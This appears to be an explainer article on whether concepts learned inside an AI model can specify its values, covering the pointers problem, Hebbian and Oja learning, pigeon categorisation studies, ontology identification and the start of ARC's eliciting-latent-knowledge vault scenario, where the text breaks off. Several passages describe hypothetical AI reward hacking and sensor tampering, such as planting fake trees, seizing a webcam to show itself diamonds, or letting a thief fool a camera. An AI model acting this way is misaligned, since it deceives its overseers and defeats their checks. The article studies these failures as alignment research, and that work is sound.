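# Can concepts learned inside an AI model be used to specify its values?

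## What does it mean to specify values through a learned concept?

Value specification is the task of stating what an AI should pursue in a form that the AI will act on. Designers usually attempt it by writing down a goal or rewarding behaviour they approve of. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have proposed using a concept the AI has already learned. A neural network trained to predict text or images forms internal concepts, which are patterns that respond to a category, such as trees, and that the network uses in its predictions. It forms them without being given definitions. If a learned concept, such as human welfare, is close enough to the human one, designers could in principle look for it inside the network and make it the goal.

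### The tree exchange

Samuel Nellessen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner (2022), in *Introduction to Hebbian Natural Abstractions*, illustrate the difficulty with an imagined conversation. A person tells an advanced AI that people value trees, and points to a few in a backyard. The AI takes this to mean only the trees in that backyard, and prepares to measure the arrangement of their molecules. The person objects that trees elsewhere count too, and that the molecules as such do not matter. The AI then finds that one of the neighbour's trees is papier-mâché. The person has to explain that human judgements about trees can be wrong, and that people care about the trees themselves, whatever anyone believes about them. The AI asks how it is supposed to know the relation between the person's beliefs and the world.

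Each of the AI's misreadings is consistent with everything the person had said by then. Someone who points at some trees might care only about those trees, and a list of molecules accurately describes the things in the backyard. More examples help with the first mistake, but they include a papier-mâché tree that the person mistook for a real one, so an AI that learned faithfully from them would have learned that papier-mâché trees count.

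People rarely have this trouble with each other. A speaker can describe a tree as "the green, leafy thing that isn't a cabbage" because the listener already has nearly the same concept and fills in the rest. Nellessen and Kirchner find this hopeful, because an AI that acquired its concepts the way people do might have a much easier time understanding what "tree" refers to. They are mainly interested in concepts like "happy person", where an AI that misunderstood might accept a fixed grin as happiness.

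### The pointers problem

The general form of the difficulty is the pointers problem, which John Wentworth described in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He took the name from earlier posts by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Wentworth models the human as an idealised agent. The agent has a model of the world, consisting of causally linked variables X, and a utility function u(X) that measures how good each state of those variables is. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], calculated using its own model.

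Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning that the agent infers them rather than observing them directly. For example, the eye receives light, from which the agent infers a tree. The inputs to the utility function are therefore mostly variables in the agent's model, and to help the agent, a second system has to identify what they refer to. Wentworth asks "what functions of what variables (if any)" in the environment, or in another model of the world, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model. He adds that it is unclear what "correspond" means here.

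An AI that simply serves a person's own estimate of how good things are can fail that person, who wants u(X) itself to be high and whose estimate is only a best guess at it. Wentworth gives the example of an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a country that seldom makes the news. If the pictures leave out the genocide, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If the person does see a few pictures of mass graves and ranks them low, the AI may learn to prefer killings that nobody hears about.

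But then there has to be a fact about what u(X) is, and sometimes there is none. Suppose a person values the happiness of ghosts. They want the ghosts to be happy, and merely believing it would not satisfy them, yet nothing in the world corresponds to the variable. An AI that adopts the human's model of the world inherits its errors and predicts badly, but a better model may not contain the things the human cares about. Observing people's behavior doesn't solve this either. Even a perfectly rational agent acts on its estimates, so its choices don't reveal how much it values things it cannot affect, such as the happiness of strangers it will never meet.

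*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) uses depression as an example. People talk about depression as though it were one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI might model all of those phenomena in detail without having a variable for depression. That AI ought to be better able to help than anyone, yet the goal "reduce depression" wouldn't refer to anything in its model. It should certainly not adopt the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured.

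The concept "tree" looks more promising than "ghost" or "depression". Wentworth points out that "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice the same pattern, because its predictive power comes from the world, not the observer. The proposal to use learned concepts rests on this observation. If many human concepts are like "tree", a system that learns to predict the world well may already contain concepts that match them.

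### Three ways to specify a value

A written definition might describe a tree as a tall perennial plant with a woody trunk, but "plant", "woody" and "trunk" are latent variables too, and each needs its own link to whatever the AI's model contains. Defining a tree in terms of atoms would remove the vagueness, but nobody could write such a definition. It would also tie the goal to one theory of physics. The diamond maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI built only to make diamond, illustrates this problem.

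Designers who train a system with rewards do not have to define what they want. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a score for what it does, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. Someone who wanted trees could reward the system whenever a human judge saw one. But the reward depends on the judge's verdict, so planting convincing fakes would earn the same reward as planting trees. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, Seth Herd (2024) compares the method to teaching an alien the meaning of kindness by showing it scenes of people helping one another. The alien might learn the right concept, or it might learn a similar one that is wrong in an important way, such as charity with a bad connotation.

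Herd's alternative is to read the alien's mind and call out "that!" when it happens to be thinking of kindness. Applied to an AI, this means letting the system learn about the world by whatever method works, then picking the goal from the concepts it has formed. Wentworth's version, summarised in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is to understand abstraction well enough to interpret an AI's internals, look through its concepts for a good target, and redirect its problem-solving towards that target. He calls the last step "retargeting the search", a phrase from his earlier post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Herd groups Wentworth's plan with one by the researcher Steven Byrnes for brain-like AI and with his own for agents built on language models.

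The main attraction of specifying values through a learned concept is that designers would only have to recognise a complicated concept rather than build it out of definitions or rewards. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, Wentworth gives a rough calculation of how many possible rules there are for sorting one-megabyte images into those that contain an apple and those that do not. He counts about 2^(2^1,000,000) rules, and finding the right one by brute force would take something like 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies need only one or two examples, so they must already be disposed to divide the world into things like apples, and the word only has to select among a few candidates. If a trained model has a similar stock of candidates, a designer can hope to select among them too.

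Herd also expects concepts learned through prediction to be better than any that rewards could produce. A system that predicts what comes next can compare its whole prediction with what happened, while a reward is a single number. More information per example should produce richer concepts, and richer concepts should hold up better in unfamiliar situations. This argument is plausible, but it rests on intuition. When asked for evidence that prediction yields better representations, Herd said he knew of no rigorous comparison. He also goes too far when he writes that specifying values through a learned concept removes the worry that training will produce a system with a goal other than the intended one. This is true only if the selected concept actually drives the system's behaviour, and showing that it does is a large part of the task.

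The proposal also overlaps with reward-based training. In constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, designers write principles in ordinary language, which the model interprets using concepts it has already learned. The principles then shape the model's behaviour through reinforcement learning, so Herd counts the method as a mixed case. He also grants a commenter's point that ordinary training on human feedback may work by picking out concepts the model already has, though nobody checks which ones. The proposal differs from these methods in that people deliberately choose the concept and attach it directly to the goal.

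### The technical vocabulary

Activations are the internal numbers a network computes while processing an input. A language model computes thousands of them when it processes a sentence about pruning an oak. The information that the sentence is about a tree is spread over many artificial neurons, rather than held in a single one as researchers once hoped, and each of those neurons also helps represent other things.

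A concept direction is a direction in a model's activation space along which a concept is more or less present. To look for a tree direction, a researcher can run the model on many passages about trees and average the activations. *The Story So Far* (2026), an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a toy network of three neurons. If the average is [0.8, 0, 0.35], the candidate direction is the arrow from the origin to that point.

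A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. A tree probe takes in the activations and returns a score for how strongly "tree" is present. Its accuracy depends on its training examples, so a probe trained on forestry manuals might miss the trees in a fairy tale.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. It learns this dictionary without labels, so researchers don't have to choose which concepts to look for in advance. They look through the features after training, and if one is active when the text is about trees, they may call it a "tree feature", but that interpretation can be wrong. *The Story So Far* describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no evident connection.

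Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a concept direction to its activations or removing one. If a researcher adds the tree direction while a model is describing a harbour, the description should start to include trees. Other effects can be less intuitive. Anthropic blocked features for security risks and unsafe code in its model Claude Mythos Preview, hoping to curb reckless actions. The model instead became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those features to recognise what it should avoid.

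A system's world model represents how things are and what would happen. In a gardening AI, it would predict that a sapling without water will die. The value function scores thoughts, plans or states as better or worse, and would rank watering the sapling above paving over it. A commenter on Herd's post observed that the same intervention has different effects in the two parts. Strengthening "tree" in the world model makes the AI expect trees that are not there, whereas tying a high score to "tree" in the value function makes it want trees.

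### Four conditions

For the proposal to work, all of the following have to be true.

1. The right concept exists in the model.
2. People can find it.
3. They can make it the goal.
4. It keeps its meaning while the AI optimises for it and goes on learning.

A large model almost certainly has some concept of trees, but it is less clear that it has the concepts that matter most for human values. A reader of Wentworth's 2025 update objected that love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural categories for creatures with human minds, but much less so for an AI. The theory has so far done little to answer this objection. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises the mathematical work on natural concepts for repeatedly using gases, dogs, teacups and trees as examples and very rarely considering friendship, loyalty or goodness.

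Finding the concept means distinguishing it from similar concepts. A model of human writing probably represents trees, pictures of trees, and whatever people call a tree. These go together across nearly all of its training data, so a probe that has identified the wrong one will still score well on any ordinary test. The difference matters when the concept is used as a goal, because an AI with the goal of producing things that people call trees could meet it with papier-mâché ones.

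Understanding a concept also doesn't make a system care about what the concept refers to. A historian can explain exactly what a medieval monk meant by sin and feel no urge to avoid it. An AI might have an excellent concept of trees and be indifferent to them, so someone has to connect the concept to whatever part of the system selects its actions. A system with a separate value function has an obvious place to make that connection. Herd doubts that a language model on its own has any such part, which is one reason he does not favour steering as a way to give it goals.

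Even a successful connection might not last. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once the measure is optimised, and Demski treats this as the reason an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough. A direction that separates trees from lampposts in ordinary photographs has not been tested against an optimiser searching for whatever object gives the highest reading, which need not be a tree. Herd also notes that what a representation does in a network changes if any part of the network continues to learn, so the AI could drift away from the goal even if nobody changes the goal itself. He infers that designers will want to keep the ability to correct the system, and that they may do better to start with a simpler target than human flourishing, such as doing what its users mean and checking with them first.

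## How does a category such as "tree" form by association?

Most small children learn nearly the same concept of "tree" as the people around them without being given a definition. To explain this, Nellessen and Kirchner, whose imagined conversation showed that a few examples leave a concept's meaning largely open, turned to how brains learn. They took a simple learning rule from neuroscience that needs no labels and asked what a neuron that follows it ends up responding to.

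### Hebbian learning

Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active at the same time.

Take a single neuron that receives signals x₁, …, xₙ from n others, through connections whose strengths, or weights, are w₁, …, wₙ. Its output is the weighted sum

y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = w·x.

Each signal is measured relative to its own average, so it can be negative. In the plain version of the rule, each weight changes in proportion to xᵢy. A strong connection raises the output, and a higher output strengthens the connection further. Lecture slides from MIT show that the squared length of the weight vector grows at a rate proportional to y², which is never negative, so the vector never gets shorter.

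Nellessen and Kirchner therefore add a decay term in their second post, which appeared on Nellessen's blog *Denkwiese* in December 2022:

τ dwᵢ/dt = xᵢy − ρwᵢ.

Here τ sets the speed of learning and ρ the rate at which a connection fades. Substituting the weighted sum for y gives

τ dwᵢ/dt = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼxᵢ − ρwᵢ.

The weights change slowly compared with the signals, so over many inputs only the average of each product xⱼxᵢ matters. Because the signals average to zero, this average is the covariance of the two signals, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. With all the covariances collected in a matrix C, the average change is

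τ dw/dt = Cw − ρw = (C − ρI)w,

where I is the identity matrix. Once learning has finished, the left side is zero, and

ρw = Cw.

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of C. Multiplying it by C scales it by a factor, called its eigenvalue, but leaves it on the same line. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the first principal component of the inputs, which varies the most of all weighted sums whose weights have a fixed length. Nellessen and Kirchner conclude that the neuron learns to extract this component. The neuron then summarizes its many input signals in one number that captures as much as possible of what they have in common.

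The condition that the signals average to zero matters because Hebb's rule is sensitive to the mean when the data are not centred, according to University of Edinburgh lecture slides. Without centring, a neuron could learn what its inputs look like on average and miss how they vary together. Firing rates are never negative, so a brain that used this rule would need some way to subtract the average first.

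### Linear decay and Oja's rule

Nellessen and Kirchner give stability as an advantage of their rule, and in their simulation of 250 updates, the weights explode without decay and stay fairly steady with it. But the equation doesn't show that the rule is stable in general. A steady state requires ρw = Cw, so unless ρ exactly equals an eigenvalue of C, the only steady state is the one in which every weight is zero. There is no reason for ρ to equal an eigenvalue, because ρ is a fixed property of the neuron and C depends on its inputs.

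To see what happens instead, write w as a sum of eigenvectors of C, with amounts a₁, a₂ and so on. Each amount then changes independently of the others:

aₖ(t) = aₖ(0) · exp[(λₖ − ρ)t/τ],

where λₖ is the eigenvalue. Any component whose eigenvalue is greater than ρ grows without limit, and any component whose eigenvalue is smaller dies away. So linear decay prevents an explosion only if ρ is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, and if it is any larger, the neuron forgets everything.

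The conclusion about direction still holds. The component with the largest eigenvalue always outgrows the others, or shrinks more slowly, so the weights come to point along it for any value of ρ. Schaeffer shows in *PCA Networks* that this is also true of the plain rule, in which each component grows at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Decay doesn't affect which direction the weights settle on, and it doesn't reliably stabilize their length.

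Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, had already found a rule that does both. He started by rescaling the weights after every Hebbian step so that their squares add up to one. His physiological excuse for this was that the synapses of a neuron compete for something limited, such as receptor molecules. If the learning rate η is small, a Hebbian step changes the squared length from 1 to about 1 + 2ηy², and dividing by the new length is almost the same as multiplying by 1 − ηy². This gives Oja's rule:

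Δw = ηy(x − yw).

The forgetting term is now −ηy²w. With linear decay, a connection fades at the same rate however active the neuron is. Under Oja's rule, a neuron that responds strongly also forgets quickly. On average, the weights follow

dw/dt = Cw − (wᵀCw)w,

with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time. The squared length L therefore changes at the rate 2(wᵀCw)(1 − L), which is positive when L is below one and negative when it is above. No one has to tune a decay constant to the data.

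Oja states as a theorem that if only one direction c has the largest eigenvalue, the weights converge to c when they initially overlap with it positively, and to −c when they overlap negatively. A neuron that converges to −c learns the same category with the opposite sign, so it is least active when the category is present. The rule is useful because it can extract a pattern from noisy inputs. In Oja's example, a neuron keeps receiving one fixed pattern with random noise of equal strength on every input. The top eigenvector of C is then the pattern itself, so the neuron becomes tuned to the pattern even though it never received it without noise.

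### Three cues for a tree

Suppose a neuron receives three cues about how leafy, how woody and how tall an object in view is. Each cue is standardised, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average, and each pair has a correlation of 0.6. The covariance matrix therefore has ones on its diagonal and 0.6 everywhere else. Multiplying it by (1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 in every position, so (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.2. The other two eigenvalues are both 0.4. Under Oja's rule, the weights all converge to 1/√3, or about 0.577, assuming they start on the positive side.

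With linear decay, the same neuron would need ρ to be exactly 2.2. Over a time of 50τ, its weights along this direction would grow about 22,000-fold at ρ = 2.0 and shrink by the same factor at ρ = 2.4.

Some invented scores show what the neuron has learned:

| Object | Leafy | Woody | Tall | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak in summer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Papier-mâché tree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |
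| Something leafy, otherwise average | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Oak in winter | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Telegraph pole | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Stalk of celery | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.58 |

The neuron correctly classifies the oak in summer and the celery, but it cannot distinguish a bare oak from a telegraph pole, and it responds as strongly to the papier-mâché tree as to a real one. It makes these errors even though the learning rule worked correctly. The rule finds cues that occur together, and a good imitation has all of them. The cues occur together because of whatever makes something a tree, a relationship that the theory of natural latents tries to make precise. The neuron can detect whatever makes something a tree only through those cues.

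Adding more cues helps only partly. Suppose the neuron also receives a signal for sap under the bark, with the same correlation of 0.6 to the other three. Each weight is now 0.5, and a living oak in summer scores 2.0. The papier-mâché tree, which has no sap and scores −1 on that cue, gets 1.0, but so does a living oak in winter, which lacks only leaves. A person would treat the sap as close to decisive. The rule weighs cues by how they vary together, so it can't represent that some of them matter more to what the thing is.

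The example is also simplified because all its cues relate to trees. In real visual input, brightness might well vary most. A single neuron extracts a single component, and a second neuron with the same inputs and rule would learn the same one. Oja says that a network of such neurons would need connections between them, and that many models use inhibitory connections to make neurons more selective. Even then, later components may not be recognisable categories. In this example, the remaining two eigenvalues are equal, so no direction among the differences between leafiness, woodiness and height has more variance than another.

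Nellessen and Kirchner also consider a recurrent circuit, in which all the neurons in a layer are connected to each other. If signals from the previous layer dominate their activity, the weight between neurons i and j follows τ dwᵢⱼ/dt = xᵢxⱼ − ρwᵢⱼ. The weights settle at W = C/ρ, a scaled copy of the correlations in the input. Linear decay is stable here because the growth term does not depend on the weight. With the three cues, the circuit amplifies their common component 5.5 times as much as any difference between them, since 2.2/0.4 = 5.5. This is useful when fog hides the top of a tree, because woodiness alone will raise the signals for leaves and height. The circuit is less useful for spotting imitations, because it fills in whatever normally accompanies the cues it receives.

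### The missing neuroscience post

The derivation shows what a model neuron would learn. Whether brains form categories this way is an empirical question. Nellessen and Kirchner promised to present the evidence in their next post, but they seem never to have published it. Nellessen's blog has the introduction from 21 November 2022 and the mathematical post from 25 December, but its later posts cover other subjects, such as whether AI systems could be sentient. Kirchner's blog, *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*, has no sequel either.

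The closest match is "Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions", a two-paragraph note that Kirchner posted in *Jan's Shortform*. He writes that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons tuned to lines of a particular orientation, and he takes this as a sign that nervous systems process information in similar ways. But he also lists differences. For example, the primary visual cortex arranges these neurons in pinwheels in only some animals. He concludes that broad principles carry over between species, while the details depend on anatomy, ancestry and environment.

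This is reasonable, but it gives the Hebbian account little support. The note does not mention Hebbian learning, and an oriented line is much simpler than a tree. Evolution could also have produced the same neurons without learning. *Hebbian Learning and Plasticity* (Gerstner, 2011) offers somewhat more relevant evidence. It reports that monkeys exposed to specific tones had measurably different auditory areas from monkeys in a normal environment. Gerstner adds that the cortex is generally believed to devote more neurons to stimuli that are frequent or important. A Hebbian rule would respond to how frequent a stimulus is, but something else would have to determine its importance.

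### Pigeons that sort photographs

Behavioural experiments have studied the category "tree" more directly. Some animals rely on very simple cues. For example, a European robin defends its territory against anything red, according to teaching notes from MIT, because rival robins have red breasts. Trees have no such simple cue, so Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, used them to test whether a pigeon could learn a category that people cannot easily define.

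The experiment used 1,840 colour slides, half of which showed a tree or part of one. Cable took the photographs in New England in all four seasons, from near and far, often with the tree off to one side or partly hidden. The only restriction was that no slide contained shrubs or bushes, which avoided arguments about borderline cases. Each of four hungry pigeons saw 80 slides a day, for an average of 30 seconds each. If a slide contained a tree, pecking a key produced food from time to time. If it did not, pecking produced nothing, and the slide stayed on until the bird had stopped pecking for ten seconds.

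After about 75 sessions with slides from a general pool, the pigeons had ten sessions in which every slide was new. Each bird's score was the chance that it pecked faster at a randomly chosen tree slide than at a randomly chosen slide without a tree. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. Three of the birds had median scores of about 0.9 and the fourth had 0.745, for an average of 0.853. They did about as well on new slides as on the mixture of old and new ones in training, so they had not simply memorised the pictures. Other pigeons learned to recognise water and a particular woman, with an average of 0.79 for each.

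Herrnstein and colleagues picked one set of new slides that they found easy and another that they found hard. On the hard set, nine of the eleven pigeons across the three experiments fell to roughly chance. The pigeons were also more likely to peck at a slide without a tree than to ignore one with a tree. To some extent, different birds pecked most at the same treeless slides. Some of this agreement must be because they all saw the slides in the same order and their pecking tended to slow down during a session.

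Herrnstein and colleagues thought these pigeons had something close to a concept of a tree. They looked for features that all the tree slides shared and found none. A tree did not have to be green, leafy, woody, vertical or branching for the birds to recognise it, and a slide without a tree could show any of these features. At least three of the four birds correctly rejected a picture of celery, which is green and leafy. The researchers therefore rejected the theory that animals classify by common elements, and suggested that pigeons respond to clusters of features roughly as people do.

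This argument rules out a single defining feature but not a weighted sum. The three-cue neuron also has no necessary or sufficient cue, and it rejects celery. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2012) conclude that pigeons probably reduce complicated picture categories to a few visual features or dimensions. In *Picture perception in birds*, Weisman (2010) asks a related question, whether the labels people give to sets of photographs describe the categories that birds actually use. Herrnstein and colleagues do propose a requirement that a weighted sum cannot capture, that the green be *on the leaves*, but their experiment did not test for it. A sum of "green" and "leafy" gives the same credit for a bare tree beside a green door.

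There are also limits to what pigeons can learn from pictures. In a later experiment, pigeons trained for 49 sessions failed to sort 80 drawings by whether a dot lay inside a closed curve. They had limited success only after the experimenters coloured the insides red and gradually removed the colour. People find this task much easier than saying what trees have in common. If pigeons grouped things by general principles like ours, they should also have found the dot task easier than recognising trees. The result fits better with the idea that pigeons are very good at combining visual features and poor at relations that no such combination captures.

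The experiment has another problem when applied to value specification. A photograph of a tree looks like a tree but isn't one. The pigeons got food for responding to how the photographs looked, so their training could not have taught them to care about the difference. Herrnstein and colleagues describe no imitation trees among their slides, but if the experimenters had mistaken one for a real tree, a bird that rejected it would have lost food. An AI that learns from a human judge is in the same position.

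The transfer to new slides is still impressive, and Herrnstein and colleagues' explanation of it bears on the hope that an AI will form human concepts. They thought the slides *activated* a category in the pigeon rather than defined one, because any finite set of pictures fits a limitless number of categories. They also cite an unpublished experiment by John Cerella in which pigeons may have learned to recognise silhouettes of oak leaves from one positive example and 40 negative ones. Wentworth raised the same puzzle about babies and apples. Herrnstein and colleagues did not conclude that pigeons are born with a concept of trees, since other pigeons learned to recognise one young woman from Cambridge in the same way, and evolution could not have prepared them for her. They inferred that pigeons have a more general inborn tendency to prefer some categories to others.

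Herrnstein and colleagues hold that two organisms form equivalent categories from the same pictures because they share "not only the stimuli but also the genetic constraints". Wentworth emphasizes patterns in the world that any good predictor should find. The pigeon results can't settle which explanation is right, because pigeons share both a world and much of their ancestry with people. An AI shares only the world, and learns about most of it through human text and images. If Herrnstein and colleagues are right, whether an AI's concepts match ours will depend on whether its designers happen to have given it similar preferences among categories.

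### Learning by prediction

Most of today's networks do not learn by Hebbian association. Training adjusts a language model's weights to reduce the error in its predictions of the next piece of text. As Schaeffer describes it, the Hebbian approach starts from an update rule and then works out what the rule achieves, while the more common approach starts from an objective and derives the update rule from it.

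The simplest predictive rule looks a lot like Hebb's. If a neuron has to predict a quantity t from its inputs, gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η(t − y)xᵢ.

The rule still uses the input xᵢ, but multiplies it by the error t − y instead of the output y. Learning stops when the prediction is right, so the weights do not grow without limit as they do under the plain Hebbian rule. Oja's rule falls between the two. Its bracketed term, x − yw, is the difference between the input and the copy of it that the neuron could rebuild from its output. When the weights have length one, the rule is exactly gradient descent on the size of that difference.

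Prediction also handles overlapping cues better. Suppose we predict leafiness from woodiness and height, again with correlations of 0.6. In the recurrent circuit with ρ = 1, each cue has a connection of 0.6 to leafiness, so an object that scores 1 on both produces a signal of 1.2. That is too high, because woody things tend to be tall and the circuit counts part of the evidence twice. The predictive rule converges to weights of 0.375 and predicts 0.75, which is the best linear prediction.

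A large network applies this idea through many layers. It passes the output error back through all of them, so even a weight deep inside the network changes according to its effect on the final prediction, whereas a Hebbian connection changes only according to the activity at its two ends. Because the layers are nonlinear, the network can also represent combinations that no single weighted sum can express, such as green on the leaves, or woody and tall but not a telegraph pole.

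This pushes a predictive model to separate real trees from imitations wherever the difference affects what comes next. Text about a papier-mâché tree is likely to mention glue, paint or a school play, and unlikely to mention roots, so a model that confused it with an oak would make worse predictions. Kirchner, summarising an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, says that language models learn to model hidden properties of the process that produced their training data, which goes far beyond learning which words occur together. He also argues that later training with rewards now does more than bring out what the model learned from prediction, and that enough of this training creates new circuitry.

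The contrast with brains is less sharp than this suggests, because brains also seem to learn from errors. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes work showing that some dopamine neurons behave much like an error signal for predictions of reward, so the Hebbian neuron doesn't capture everything a child does when learning about trees. Learning by prediction is also limited by the data. If distinguishing real trees from good imitations never helped a model predict its training data, the model would gain nothing by representing the difference. Even when a model does distinguish them, prediction doesn't indicate which a person has in mind.

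## What is the ontology identification problem?

An ontology is the set of kinds of things a mind or model uses to represent the world. When an AI learns by prediction, its designers don't choose its ontology, and the ontology may change as the AI learns more. The ontology identification problem is how to link a goal to the right things in such a model and keep it linked to them. People face something similar when their beliefs change. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes a devout Christian who loses her faith. She may still want to help the poor, but her reason came from a Bible she no longer believes in, so she has to find another basis for the goal.

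### The diamond maximiser

Human values are vague and complicated, and that alone could explain why they are hard to specify. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) removed this complication by choosing a goal with an exact definition. He asked for a program that would make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. He considered the problem extremely hard even with such a simple goal and unlimited computing power.

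The companion page *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, a wiki Yudkowsky started, distinguishes two problems the designers might face. They might not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, or they might know this but be unable to find the carbon atoms in the AI's model of the world.

The classic agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers all programs that have fewer than *l* bits and run in less than time *t*. Suppose AIXI-tl receives images from a webcam in a room. The programs that best predict those images presumably contain a representation of the room, but each could store it in a different format. The designers know what a program's output means, because the output has to match what the webcam sends, but they can't interpret anything else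 in the program. They could define the goal in terms of images of diamonds, but then the agent would do best by taking control of the webcam and showing itself pictures of diamonds.

The designers could instead allow only hypotheses that they can read. If they know about atoms but not nuclear physics, they might restrict the AI to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds with, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects with exactly four others of type 6 on their lists. When the AI sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow that. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer built from classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the webcam.

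The AI's utility function applies only to carbon atoms that are basic constituents of reality, and our universe has none. The AI would therefore try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. A person who wanted diamonds would decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and go on wanting diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding.

Building in today's physics would prevent this failure, but physicists have worked with quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. A practical AI would also run into the problem much sooner. It would think about wings when doing aerodynamics and atoms when doing chemistry, rather than model a whole aeroplane atom by atom. Its representation of diamonds could change because it found a more efficient way to compute, without any discovery in physics.

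Most of the other proposals on the page restrict the AI to a language that represents objects and causes explicitly, such as a network of variables that influence each other over time. The hope is that the best hypothesis in this language will already have a category for diamond. The designers could then find it by searching for things that each bond to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search whenever the model changes. But they would have to guess how the model represents bonding. The network might also represent the world only by simulating some other program, which would leave the designers no better off than with AIXI.

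Labelled pictures might help if the AI could take "diamond" to mean whatever caused the pictures of diamonds, but those pictures also have other causes, such as the lamp and the photographer. The AI could ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would first have to identify the programmers, and it could lose track of them just as it lost track of carbon.

Some unclear cases have no factual answer. Once the AI knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition settles this by allowing any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written it. Arbital compares the carbon-14 question to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some parts of a human mind but not others.

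Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), objected in the comments that the difficulty comes from the toy example. He argued that nobody seriously proposes to specify human values by writing out a model of the world and marking the valuable parts. If an AI had learned from its perceptions what a programmer is, it could use the same learning process to work out what a programmer is under a new theory of physics. This is a good objection to hand-written models, but it assumes that the AI learned the right concept. Christiano's later work shows why that isn't safe to assume.

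### De Blanc's translation between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) proposed a formula for utility rebinding in very small models, so the claim on Arbital that nobody has a candidate formula is too strong. De Blanc says an ontological crisis happens when an agent replaces the ontology in which its goal is defined.

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. In the old model, the matrix T₀ˣ contains the probabilities that action x moves the agent from one state to another, and A₀ contains the probabilities that each state produces each observation. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the corresponding matrices for the new model. The utility function U gives a value to each old state. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states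 it maps to, weighted by these probabilities.

To find φ, he also uses a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, and requires each model to simulate the other as well as possible. Suppose we translate a new state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as taking the action in the new model, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc therefore minimises

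Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over all the states. (The printed formula has extra factors in the observation terms, but the matrix sizes then don't match, and de Blanc's explanation in words leaves them out.)

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and mapped the new middle square to the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half each. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as most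 people would expect.

The result is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give the new middle square a utility of 0.503. The old goal doesn't determine whether the middle square counts, so the method assigns it a value about halfway between counting and not counting. It would presumably treat carbon-14 similarly, whatever the designers would have wanted.

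De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for finite models with fixed sensors and actions, and the computation is impractical for large ones. It also requires a complete description of both models, but for human values the old model would be the one in a person's head, which nobody can write down as a matrix.

### The vault and its two reporters

ARC restated the problem for models that learn from data. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI chooses actions whose predicted footage people rate highly. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place.

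To predict the false image, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so they train the reporter on simple cases where any tampering is obvious.

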